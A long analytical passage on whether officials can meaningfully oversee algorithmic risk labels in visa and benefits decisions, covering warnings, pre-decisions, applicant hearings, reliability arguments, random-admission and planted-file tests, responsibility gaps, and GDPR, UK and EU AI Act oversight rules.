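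Warnings could make the shortage of time worse. Suppose a system runs ten independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing a warning on a correctly flagged file. About 40 per cent of those files will then have at least one warning. An officer with 25 Red files a day would find warnings on about ten of them even if every flag were correct. Looking into them at five minutes a file would take fifty minutes, the time the office allowed for three Red files. A higher threshold for warnings would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge this trade-off and leave open where to set the threshold.

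They also worry about an officer who receives only undercutting defeaters, which raise doubts about the label without supporting a decision. The calculation above suggests a partial answer. If a flag turns out to be worthless, the officer should treat the applicant like anyone without a rating. Where most applicants are honest, this favours a benefits claimant whose payments are at stake, but it may not help a visa applicant, who has to persuade the officer that she will leave the country.

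Another difficulty is that a fraudster who knows what counts in an applicant's favour can try to fake it. The Dutch model used the distance between the family's address and the childcare provider's as one factor, and this became well known after a few years. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think fraudsters then probably chose providers with the distance in mind, though they couldn't confirm it. An agency that expects its list of defeaters to leak should rely on facts that are much harder to fake, such as years of tax payments.

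Finally, the officer depends on whoever builds the warnings. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that defeaters reduce dependence on the main algorithm but usually not on the system as a whole. If the Allegheny software had drawn its warnings from the same faulty queries as its scores, it would have counted a family's history as zero in both and given no warning of the error.

An officer may also take the lack of a warning as proof that the label is right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that telling operators when a system has found no defeaters could help, but the used-car experiment gives a reason for caution. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the main advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. Both extra verdicts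 came from the same AI model, so they weren't independent opinions. Yet when people could see that the verdicts agreed, they rejected wrong advice only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent when they couldn't.

Seeing the two verdicts conflict made no difference to people's decisions. Ignoring the conflict did no harm here because it didn't predict errors, though the participants had no way of knowing that. The result may count against defeaters, but it is unknown whether participants would have heeded a conflict that did predict errors.

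### Deciding before seeing the label

Some researchers would have an officer record a provisional decision before seeing the label. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a case before they can rely on the AI's answer. It is meant to prevent anchoring, where people's own answers shift towards the first one they see. According to research that Mishra and colleagues review, it reduces overreliance but requires more effort.

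Deciding before seeing the label protects the evidence an officer already has, but adds none. If the officer has interviewed the applicant and found her plans convincing, an early decision records that opinion before a Red label can influence it. The officer's agreement or disagreement with the label is then informative. The agency can also use the record to test whether its officers have information that the software lacks. But an officer with no evidence can only guess, and a guess that matches the label gives no reason to trust it.

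People may also stick to their guesses. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt a conflicting AI answer, with about 42 per cent lower odds of switching for each extra point of confidence. This resistance is useful if confidence reflects knowledge, but in that experiment it often can't have, since participants were right only half the time even after seeing answers from a system with a record of about 76 per cent accuracy. A visa office that adopted this procedure would do well to ask officers what evidence supports their provisional decision, as well as how sure they are.

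The procedure also requires that the officer not know the label at the start. That is hard to arrange in an office like Croydon, where the rating determined each file's queue and the time allowed for it.

### Hearing the applicant

An applicant can supply facts about herself that the software never had and that no explanation of the software could provide. The woman from Tunis might send a letter from her employer confirming the date she is due back at work. A parent in the Netherlands could have sent a letter from the childcare provider confirming that the children attended. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest telling people which factors counted most against them, so that they know what to send.

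Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that an explanation gives people understanding and contestability gives them a way to act on it, and that a challenge made without an explanation is arbitrary.

Even a true explanation can mislead an applicant. Arunkumar V gives the example of an American family who apply for public housing but have too many assets and also own a suitable home, either of which is enough to disqualify them. A language model correctly explains that their assets are over the limit, but if they reduce their assets and reapply, they will be refused again because of the home. He tested 20 language models on such denials. In 37 per cent of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, no change to the cited facts would have prevented another refusal. The leading models avoided the problem in 92 to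 99 per cent of cases. Asking for every reason helped the weaker models, and a visa applicant who wants to contest a flag also needs every reason.

The applicant's evidence must also be easier for an honest person to produce than for someone who plans to stay. A promise to go home doesn't meet this requirement because anyone can make one. An employer's letter may meet it if the officer can telephone the employer.

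A hearing can still hurt people who don't reply. In the first invented example, 30 of the 100 flagged applicants would overstay and 70 would go home. Suppose the office invites all of them to send more evidence, and 35 of the 70 send a convincing letter, as do 6 of the 30. The risk among those who reply falls to about 15 per cent, and officers can reasonably treat them more favourably. Among the 59 who don't reply, the risk rises from 30 per cent to about 41, although 35 of them would have gone home. Moreira and colleagues warn that differences in expertise, access and time can shut some people out of contesting a decision. Some of these applicants may have had no lawyer, or an employer who doesn't write letters. They now look riskier than they did before the office asked, and an officer who doesn't know why they didn't reply can't correct for that.

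## Whether control can lie with the agency instead of the officer

A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic after a blood test usually hasn't seen the sample and couldn't explain how the laboratory's machine works. She relies on the result because such tests have a good record, and few people would say she has lost control of the treatment. If a risk label were as dependable as a blood test, a visa officer might be right to follow it without checking it. On this objection to the argument against the unverified override, the officer can't verify the label but doesn't need to.

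### The case for relying on a reliable system

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this position for medical AI, calling it computational reliabilism. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way nobody can follow. On their view, hospital staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the system reliably produces right doses. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does: tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result isn't just a quirk of the model, the system's record in earlier use, and the judgement of experts.

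They doubt that explanations could do this instead. A second program produces the heat map or decision tree meant to explain an opaque program, and the doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program. In a reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original article elsewhere calls transparency necessary for establishing reliability.

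Durán and Jongsma claim only that reliability justifies a belief, which leaves open what to do about it. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first. Likewise, an officer who rightly believes that one in eight flagged applicants overstays must still decide whether to refuse a particular applicant.

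In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange considers a stronger view, which he calls AI preemptionism. On this view, once a system has proved more reliable than you, its answer should replace your own reasons instead of being weighed against them. Suppose the software judges 900 of 1,000 files correctly, an officer working alone judges 750 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 300 files, and the software will be correct on about 225 of those. An officer who always follows the software gets 900 files right, compared with 825 for one who sides with their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements.

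Lange nonetheless rejects preemptionism, because a system may not have taken into account everything its user knows, and its success may lead the user to assume that it has. He would have people defer by default but reconsider when the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable person or system reaches a different answer, or when the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't use. If the officer can see that the software used another person's records in 40 of the 75 files it got wrong, overriding only those 40 raises the number of correct decisions to 940.

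An officer who sees only the word Red will find this rule hard to follow. The officer doesn't know which applicants the agency tested the software on, whether the software has a pattern of errors, or which factors it used. Someone has to supply that information before the officer can know when to stop deferring to the software.

### Would a visa label qualify?

A hospital can compare dose-AI's results with what happened to patients. The Home Office can't reliably estimate overstaying even among the people it admits, and it has no outcomes for those it refuses. It therefore lacks much of the first and third of the four kinds of evidence. It has expert judgement, but its officers rarely learn how their decisions turned out, so they aren't well placed to vouch for the software.

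A good overall score wouldn't be enough either. Overstaying is rare, so the officer needs to know the precision of the flags, which is the share of them that are right. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later statement of computational reliabilism, counts an algorithm as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, the software meets that standard because it labels 89.6 per cent of them correctly, yet only one flag in eight is right. Software that never flagged anybody would also meet it, since it would be correct for 98 per cent of applicants, but it would be useless.

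The precision must also hold for the kind of applicant the officer is judging. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Suppose that the 11,200 people flagged in the visa example are 5,200 family visitors, of whom 1,300 would overstay, and 6,000 business travellers, of whom 100 would. The average risk of overstaying is 12.5 per cent, but the risk is 25 per cent for the family visitors and under 2 per cent for the business travellers. If a wrong admission is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the office should refuse people whose risk is above about 9 per cent. An office that knew only the average would refuse everyone flagged, including 5,900 business travellers who would have gone home.

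A precision that was once correct can also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that rightly gives more serious cancer diagnoses to people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep giving the more serious diagnoses, and some patients may have surgery they don't need. These errors are hard to notice because a patient who does well after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. A visa office has the same difficulty noticing unnecessary refusals.

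Lange thinks few current AI systems meet his conditions, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close. A visa label like those the Home Office has used would be unlikely to meet the conditions.

If an agency solved these problems and gave its officers a well-tested label, an officer with no other evidence would be right to follow it. But the officer would catch none of the label's errors, so the measure of control introduced earlier would still be zero. This seems to be justified delegation rather than control, because the officer defers to a label that is more reliable than their own judgment. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors who operate MRI scanners without fully understanding them are still sufficiently in control. But a doctor can compare a scan with the patient's symptoms or order another test. The MRI example is a good response to worries about opacity, but it is less convincing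 when the officer has nothing to check the label against.

The objection therefore shows that it isn't always wrong to follow a label unchecked, but not that the officer controls the label's errors. It also assumes that someone has measured those errors and would act if they got worse, which only the agency could do.

### What the agency decides

Before an officer opens a file, other people have decided what the software should predict, what data it may use and how high a score must be to produce a flag. Someone also has the power to withdraw the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls such people "over the loop" because they set a system's objectives and review its overall performance without handling individual cases.

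Each of these choices can affect more applicants than an officer could in a career. Risk profiles built from asylum claims and past refusals, as the Home Office's are, will flag different people from profiles built on overstaying. Leaving out nationality would also change who is flagged. Raising the threshold, as in the earlier example, would keep thousands of people from being wrongly flagged but miss more overstayers.

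Baum and Laux distinguish this kind of influence by its timing. People can set limits on a system in advance, or review its results afterwards and correct it for future cases. Neither can undo a refusal the office has already issued. But later review can partly compensate when a frontline officer is too involved in a process to judge it independently, provided that the reviewers are separate from the people who run it.

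An agency can also have an illusion of control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that appear to maintain control but weaken it in practice "fictional human oversight". It proposes asking whether the institution can still slow, challenge and stop the system, and whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to use their own judgement.

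The Home Office could stop the streaming tool, and did so within a week in August 2020, but it is less clear that it knew when it should. It acted after a legal challenge, and its managers had counted refusals, which doesn't measure how many ratings were wrong. An agency that can't tell whether a tool works has much the same problem in deciding when to withdraw it as an officer has in deciding when to override a label they can't check.

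Withdrawal also gets harder with time. Kuilman argues that technology becomes entrenched as people build policies and institutions around it. At Croydon's targets, the 13,560 Green applications from the first two months of 2017 needed about 181 days of an officer's work, compared with about 542 at the pace for Red files. An office staffed for the faster pace will find it difficult to give up the labels that justify that pace.

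### Admitting some flagged applicants at random

An agency could learn how many flags are wrong by admitting some flagged applicants regardless of the officer's opinion and seeing who goes home. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal overtreatment in medicine, and the same reasoning applies to visa refusals. There seems to be no published trial of this kind in visa work, so the figures here are invented.

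Officers would first process all 11,200 flagged applications as usual and record whether they would grant or refuse each one. A computer would then pick 400 of these at random, and the office would grant them all. Because the draw comes after the officers' decisions, nobody could treat the chosen files differently. When the visas expired, the office would find out who had left. The results might look like this:

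| Officer's recorded decision | Went home | Overstayed | Share who overstayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 152 | 8 | 5% |
| Refuse | 198 | 42 | 17.5% |
| All 400 | 350 | 50 | 12.5% |

The bottom row is an estimate of the label's precision. With 400 people, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 9 to 16 per cent. With 100 people and the same result, the range would be about 6 to 19 per cent, which might be too wide to justify any change.

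The other rows show that the officers would have overridden 152 of the 350 wrong flags (43 per cent) and 8 of the 50 right ones (16 per cent). Their control over the label's errors is the difference between these rates, about 0.27.

The method depends on knowing who left. In the last published British figures, 4.4 per cent of people with expired visas had no matching departure record. A similar gap here would leave about 18 of the 400 unaccounted for and could shift the estimate by more than four percentage points. Staff would have to trace those people individually.

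In this example, 42 people whom the office would otherwise have refused would overstay, while 198 would make visits they would otherwise have missed. A government may find the 42 difficult to defend, although it already refuses a larger number of people who wouldn't have overstayed, and doesn't count them. Some applicants, such as those whom specific evidence connects to violence, should be left out of the draw, but then the results won't show how accurate their flags are. Officers would also need legal authority to grant visas to people who hadn't satisfied them that they met the visitor rules.

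The trial may also be unfair, because a lottery might give different answers to two women with equally strong applications. It does at least give them the same chance, whereas the ordinary practice may refuse both because of an untested label. Telling applicants about the trial would be more honest, but those who knew they were in it might take more care to leave on time. The office could announce the trial publicly without telling anyone whether they were in the sample.

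A benefits agency could do something similar at much lower risk by continuing to pay a random sample of flagged families while it investigated them. Most of the relevant facts, such as whether the children attended childcare, would already exist for it to find.

### Planting files with the wrong label

Random admission takes months, but an agency could slip files with known errors into its officers' queues to find out sooner whether they catch mistakes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects pictures of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but hasn't disclosed. The laboratory example bears on the reliability objection because this testing is part of the reason a doctor can trust a blood test without checking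 it.

A visa office could take the files of 100 past visitors who went home on time, change the names and rate each file Red. It would also need 100 files from visitors who overstayed, also rated Red, because otherwise an officer could catch every wrong rating without any skill by overriding every Red. Officers would decide the 200 files along with their ordinary work. If they overrode 45 of the wrong ratings and 15 of the right ones, their control would be 0.30.

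Some of the planted files should contain a mistake that an officer could find, such as a refusal that belongs to someone else. Others should have accurate data but a rating that turned out to be a bad forecast. Officers might do well on the factual mistakes and no better than chance on the forecasts, which a single combined figure would hide.

The choice of test files can also make officers look better than they are. The only past applicants known to have gone home are people the office admitted, and they probably had more convincing papers than those it refused. The best test files would come from a random admission trial, which would include people who looked unconvincing and still went home. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* adds that such tests of reviewers probably overstate how much they detect, because they behave differently when they suspect a test.

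At Croydon's target of 25 Red files a day, 200 files would take eight days of an officer's time. Building the files would take longer, because an officer who telephones an employer about a planted file has to reach someone who can answer. The test also involves deceiving staff and reusing past applicants' personal records. Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are planted. Managers should be careful about using the results to discipline individuals, because a low score may only mean that the files contained nothing that could have exposed the error.

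*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such experiments with checklists. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that officers have had training and that a stop button exists, but not that anyone catches errors. Experiments can show whether anyone does, but they need expert staff, their results may not apply to another office, and they may need repeating whenever the software or the personnel change. They also need a right answer to compare with, which people disagree about for requirements such as fairness.

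AI companies have a similar gap in their testing. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, outside testers have planted failures to see what the companies' automated monitors miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who handle what the monitors flag.

### Should an agency have to justify the tool first?

Both tests assume that the agency is already using the software. Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiment with Chen, thinks agencies should have to justify using the software before they adopt it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty tools look legitimate. An agency can answer any complaint about the software by pointing to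 the official who has the final say, and agencies and vendors can shift the blame for the software's errors to that official.

The Home Office followed this pattern when it defended the streaming tool by saying that an officer decided every case on its merits. It said little about whether the ratings were accurate.

Green proposes moving the burden from the officer to the institution. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the human oversight it plans. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. A visa office would meet the evidence requirement by testing, before the label affected real applicants, whether officers could correct it.

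One objection is that this holds software to a higher standard than people. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) criticises writers who identify the weaknesses of machines without examining those of humans. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the study's algorithm, so even when an agency can't justify a tool, officers deciding without it may make more mistakes. The objection is fair, but the agency should still test the new tool, and it should test the existing practice too.

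Green may also be too pessimistic about what overseers can do, since the Allegheny call workers did correct some faulty scores. His proposal could allow for this, because agencies would present evidence about the particular kind of oversight they plan to use, and a county could present its good results.

A tool approved in advance may become inaccurate later, like the cancer algorithm after the factory closed, so the agency would have to keep testing it. Democratic review also protects visa applicants less than it protects benefit claimants. The woman from Tunis can't vote in Britain, and a government might win public approval for a tool because it leads to more refusals of people like her.

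### Who answers for a wrong refusal

Suppose again that the officer follows the Red rating and refuses the woman from Tunis, who would have gone home. Philosophers commonly hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, that they were doing wrong. They call this the epistemic condition on blame. The officer didn't know the rating was wrong, so on this view they deserve blame only if they should have known. Their ignorance is a good excuse if no available check would have exposed the mistake, but a poor one if a telephone call would have exposed it and they had time to make it. A manager who knew that nobody had measured the tool's errors, and still told officers it was accurate, has a worse excuse than the officer in either case.

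Blame doesn't always follow these distinctions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the robotics researcher David Abbink applies the idea to drivers. The article describes the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla hit a truck's trailer ten seconds after he switched on its autopilot. Abbink reports simulation studies in which people held drivers responsible even when they knew the drivers couldn't reasonably have intervened.

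A visa officer could be blamed in a similar way, since the refusal is officially the officer's decision. But critics of the streaming tool sued the Home Office, not its officers, and the Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal. Within an office, the officer most exposed to blame may be the one who overrides a label. If an officer grants a Red application and the visitor overstays, there is a record of who ignored the warning, but usually nobody finds out when an officer refuses someone who would have gone home. Fear of blame then gives officers a reason to follow the label, whether or not it is accurate.

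In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his argument that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility fail because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the problem into four gaps, which *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

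All four gaps could arise from this one refusal. There is a culpability gap if everyone involved acted reasonably on what they knew. There is a gap in moral accountability if the officer can't explain to the applicant why she seemed risky, and in public accountability if ministers can't tell Parliament how often the tool is wrong. Active responsibility means taking it on oneself to prevent harm, and it is missing if developers leave errors for officers to catch while officers assume developers have removed them.

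Philosophers disagree about how serious such gaps are. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think nobody can close them, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope. The Dutch compensation scheme gives the deflationists some support, because the government could pay wrongly accused parents without first deciding which official was guilty. An agency can therefore answer for harm even when none of its staff is to blame. John Danaher has argued that a gap can even be welcome if it spares people the burden of a tragic choice. That may relieve the officer, but it still leaves the applicant without an explanation or a visa.

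Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), deny that responsibility gaps exist. On their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers and regulators. They think the real danger is a control gap, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) uses "control gap" to mean a user's weakened capacity to influence outcomes.

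The officer in Croydon has a control gap in the second sense, because they can't direct overrides at the ratings that are wrong. Whether the office has a control gap in Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's sense depends on whether it wrongly refuses more people than is acceptable. An office can wrongly refuse far too many people even if every officer acts in good faith, so clearing the officer of blame doesn't rule out a control gap in the office.

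## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The refusal of the woman from Tunis may be unlawful even if nobody in the visa office deserves blame for it. A court might ask whether the decision was automated, or whether the officer's oversight of the software was effective. These questions can have different answers, because an officer who reads every file and writes every refusal is making the decisions but may still be unable to catch a wrong rating.

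In the EU, the rules on automated decisions come mostly from data protection law, and the rules on human oversight come from a newer law, the AI Act. Either law could require that a reviewer have evidence to check a risk label against, or only that the reviewer be allowed to reject the label. An agency can give reviewers that permission by adding one line to a manual, but providing evidence takes time and money.

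### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a visa refusal does. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

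The scope of Article 22 therefore depends heavily on the word "solely". If any human act were enough, an agency could avoid the article by paying a clerk to press Enter. Baum and Laux use the term "gate" for a person without whose act there is no decision. They note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a gate, and the clerk would meet that requirement.

The EU's data protection regulators ask for more in guidelines they revised in 2018. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision" who considers all the relevant data. Authority means the power to override the decision, but competence might mean only training. The duty to consider all the relevant data comes closest to requiring evidence, but an agency could say that it covers only what is already in the file, which may contain nothing that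 bears on whether the rating is right.

In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) argues that the article does not cover most of the systems that migration authorities use, because they assist officials rather than replace them. Palmiotto's opening example is the streaming tool. Palmiotto also cites the Dutch benefits scandal as proof that a system can do great harm without making the final decision.

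In the Dutch case, a family's payments were suspended before any official opened the file. The suspension looks like an automated decision in its own right, whatever the official decided later, so Article 22 may apply to it. How much the article covers depends partly on whether a court treats each step in a process as a separate decision.

### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, separated a lending decision into stages. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions, much as the Home Office said of its officers.

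The CJEU ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how the agency had reached it. A visa officer with an unexplained Red rating is in much the same position as the bank.

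The streaming tool would have been a harder case. Croydon's officers refused 51.4 per cent of Red applications, which is far from almost all. They granted 96.4 per cent of Green ones, which is the strongest evidence of automation in these figures, but applicants who receive visas have little reason to sue.

A rating can also have a large influence without deciding nearly every case. If officers would have refused 20 per cent of the Red files without seeing a rating, the colour would account for about 31 refusals in every 100 Red files. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle whether that would be enough. It also doesn't settle how the rule applies when one department both produces the rating and decides the case, since the CJEU was discussing an arrangement with separate companies.

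If a rating counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies, in which case the applicant has a right to human intervention. But the article doesn't specify what that human has to know. A second officer who sees only the same Red rating could refuse her again.

### An explanation for the applicant

People subject to automated decisions also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court hearing her case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

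The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, as described earlier. The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision. A company can't refuse to give one just by claiming a trade secret. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that the company must disclose the secret to a court or regulator, which assesses the claim.

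An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to go further and give CK a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the explanation was true. But the list would have shown only that the company applied its rule consistently, not whether CK would have paid her phone bill.

This right gives the applicant information but doesn't require an officer to have any. If software alone refuses a visa, the applicant can demand the logic behind the refusal. If an officer with real authority makes the decision after seeing an unexplained Red rating, the agency can argue that the decision wasn't automated and that this right doesn't apply. The agency therefore has an incentive to add a reviewer, even one who knows nothing about the rating, and this could leave the applicant with less information.

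Article 86 of the AI Act would narrow this gap. When an agency bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. An agency that hides the grounds from its officers would need to get them from someone else before it could answer honestly.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

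Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by giving a visa applicant a risk rating.

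Under the new law, which is more permissive, organisations can generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided that they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, but nationality does not itself count as sensitive data. Ministers can also make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. They could use this power to require that reviewers have evidence, or to declare that a fairly minimal form of review is enough.

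The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, expects more of reviewers than the statute's wording requires. In its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law, it says reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should also weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other factors into account.

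An officer who sees only the word Red can't consider the input data behind it. Under this guidance, an agency that hid the data would have trouble claiming that the officer had meaningfully reviewed the rating, though it might still claim that the officer had meaningfully decided the case. The "other factors" could be independent evidence about the rating or reasons to grant the visa regardless of it, such as that the applicant's sister is dying. The regulator could use the complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool to say what it expects in immigration work.

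### Article 14, ability by ability

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what overseers must be able to do, so far as this is appropriate and proportionate. The Act doesn't bind the Home Office, so suppose that the sister lives in Lyon and that a French officer sees a Red rating but not the grounds for it.

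The officer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. A manual could state that one flag in eight is right, if the data existed to calculate that rate. The officer might also notice a sudden run of Red ratings from one town. But without knowing the grounds for the ratings or any later outcomes, the officer couldn't tell whether the software had developed a fault or the applicants had changed.

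Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias. Training can make them aware of it, though this may not change much. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, even though they could see the scans. For an officer who sees only the label, awareness of the bias is a reason to doubt every rating equally.

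The officer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. For a Red rating, that means knowing what it predicts and how often it is right, and not treating it as a finding that this applicant will overstay. The officer needs the agency's help with this, but many agencies don't have figures on how often their ratings are right.

The officer can clearly have the fourth ability, to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, though a rule like Croydon's on Red files would weaken it. The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or stop it. An officer at a visa desk probably can't switch off the software for the whole office, so somebody more senior would have to hold that power.

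An agency could therefore train its officers, print an error rate in the manual, let them override the label freely and give a manager the stop button. It could then fairly claim to have met every item on the list. But its officers could still have no control over the label's errors, because the list doesn't expressly require that officers be given evidence about the applicant that could show a rating is wrong.

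There is a good argument that Article 14 requires more than the power to override. It demands *effective* oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an officer who can't recognise a wrong refusal does little to prevent one. Article 26 adds that the agency using the system must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include access to travel records and the time to read them. On this reading, Article 14 would require something like epistemic access, one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. But a judge would have to infer that requirement, whereas the power to override is explicit.

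### How the Act treats migration

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess the risk of irregular migration posed by someone who wants to enter the EU, those that help officials examine visa or asylum applications, and those that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. This resembles the British minister's defence of the streaming tool. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a tool that rates applicants by risk couldn't qualify. Bauer reports that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a system whose output goes through a human reviewer stays in the high-risk category if the reviewer can't in fact overturn that output.

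The streaming tool might have fallen outside the Act for another reason. To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If the tool was only a flowchart, as the minister said, Article 14 might not apply to it, although the officer would know no more about why a file was Red. The Act is mainly designed to deal with complicated software, but an agency's secrecy can just as easily keep an officer from knowing the reasons for a rating.

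Article 14 explicitly requires verification in one situation. When a system identifies a person remotely by their face or another physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. They can do this by comparing the pictures. The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, though the rest of Article 14 still does. The exception is still strange, because a face match is one of the few labels in border work that a reviewer can check directly.

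None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date. The EU's large border databases may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gives their AI components until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in service before August 2027. Once the duties apply, courts will probably need some years to settle what "effectively" means.

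### Why a passenger's name came up

EU law on air passengers has required individual review for longer and in more detail. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes a 2017 opinion in which the CJEU examined a planned agreement to send passengers' data to Canada. The court wanted a person to re-examine every positive result individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities took any measure against the passenger.

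The same court went further in June 2022, in a case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group. The case concerned an EU directive under which police units compare passenger data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court held that those criteria couldn't come from a self-learning system that changes its own criteria or their weights without human review. It reasoned that such systems are opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. Individual review would then be pointless, and passengers might lose their right to an effective remedy.

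An officer can check a match with a wanted list without knowing how the program found it, so the judgment ties checking a result too closely to knowing how the program reached it. But the court also expected reviewers to check that the matching didn't discriminate, which does require knowing the grounds for a match.

This judgment is the most demanding of the European rules discussed here on the evidence a reviewer must have. Member states must give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in the crimes covered, and must document the reviews. When the reviewer and the software disagree, authorities should give preference, where appropriate, to the reviewer's result. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, and so must the passenger, unless state security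 is at stake.

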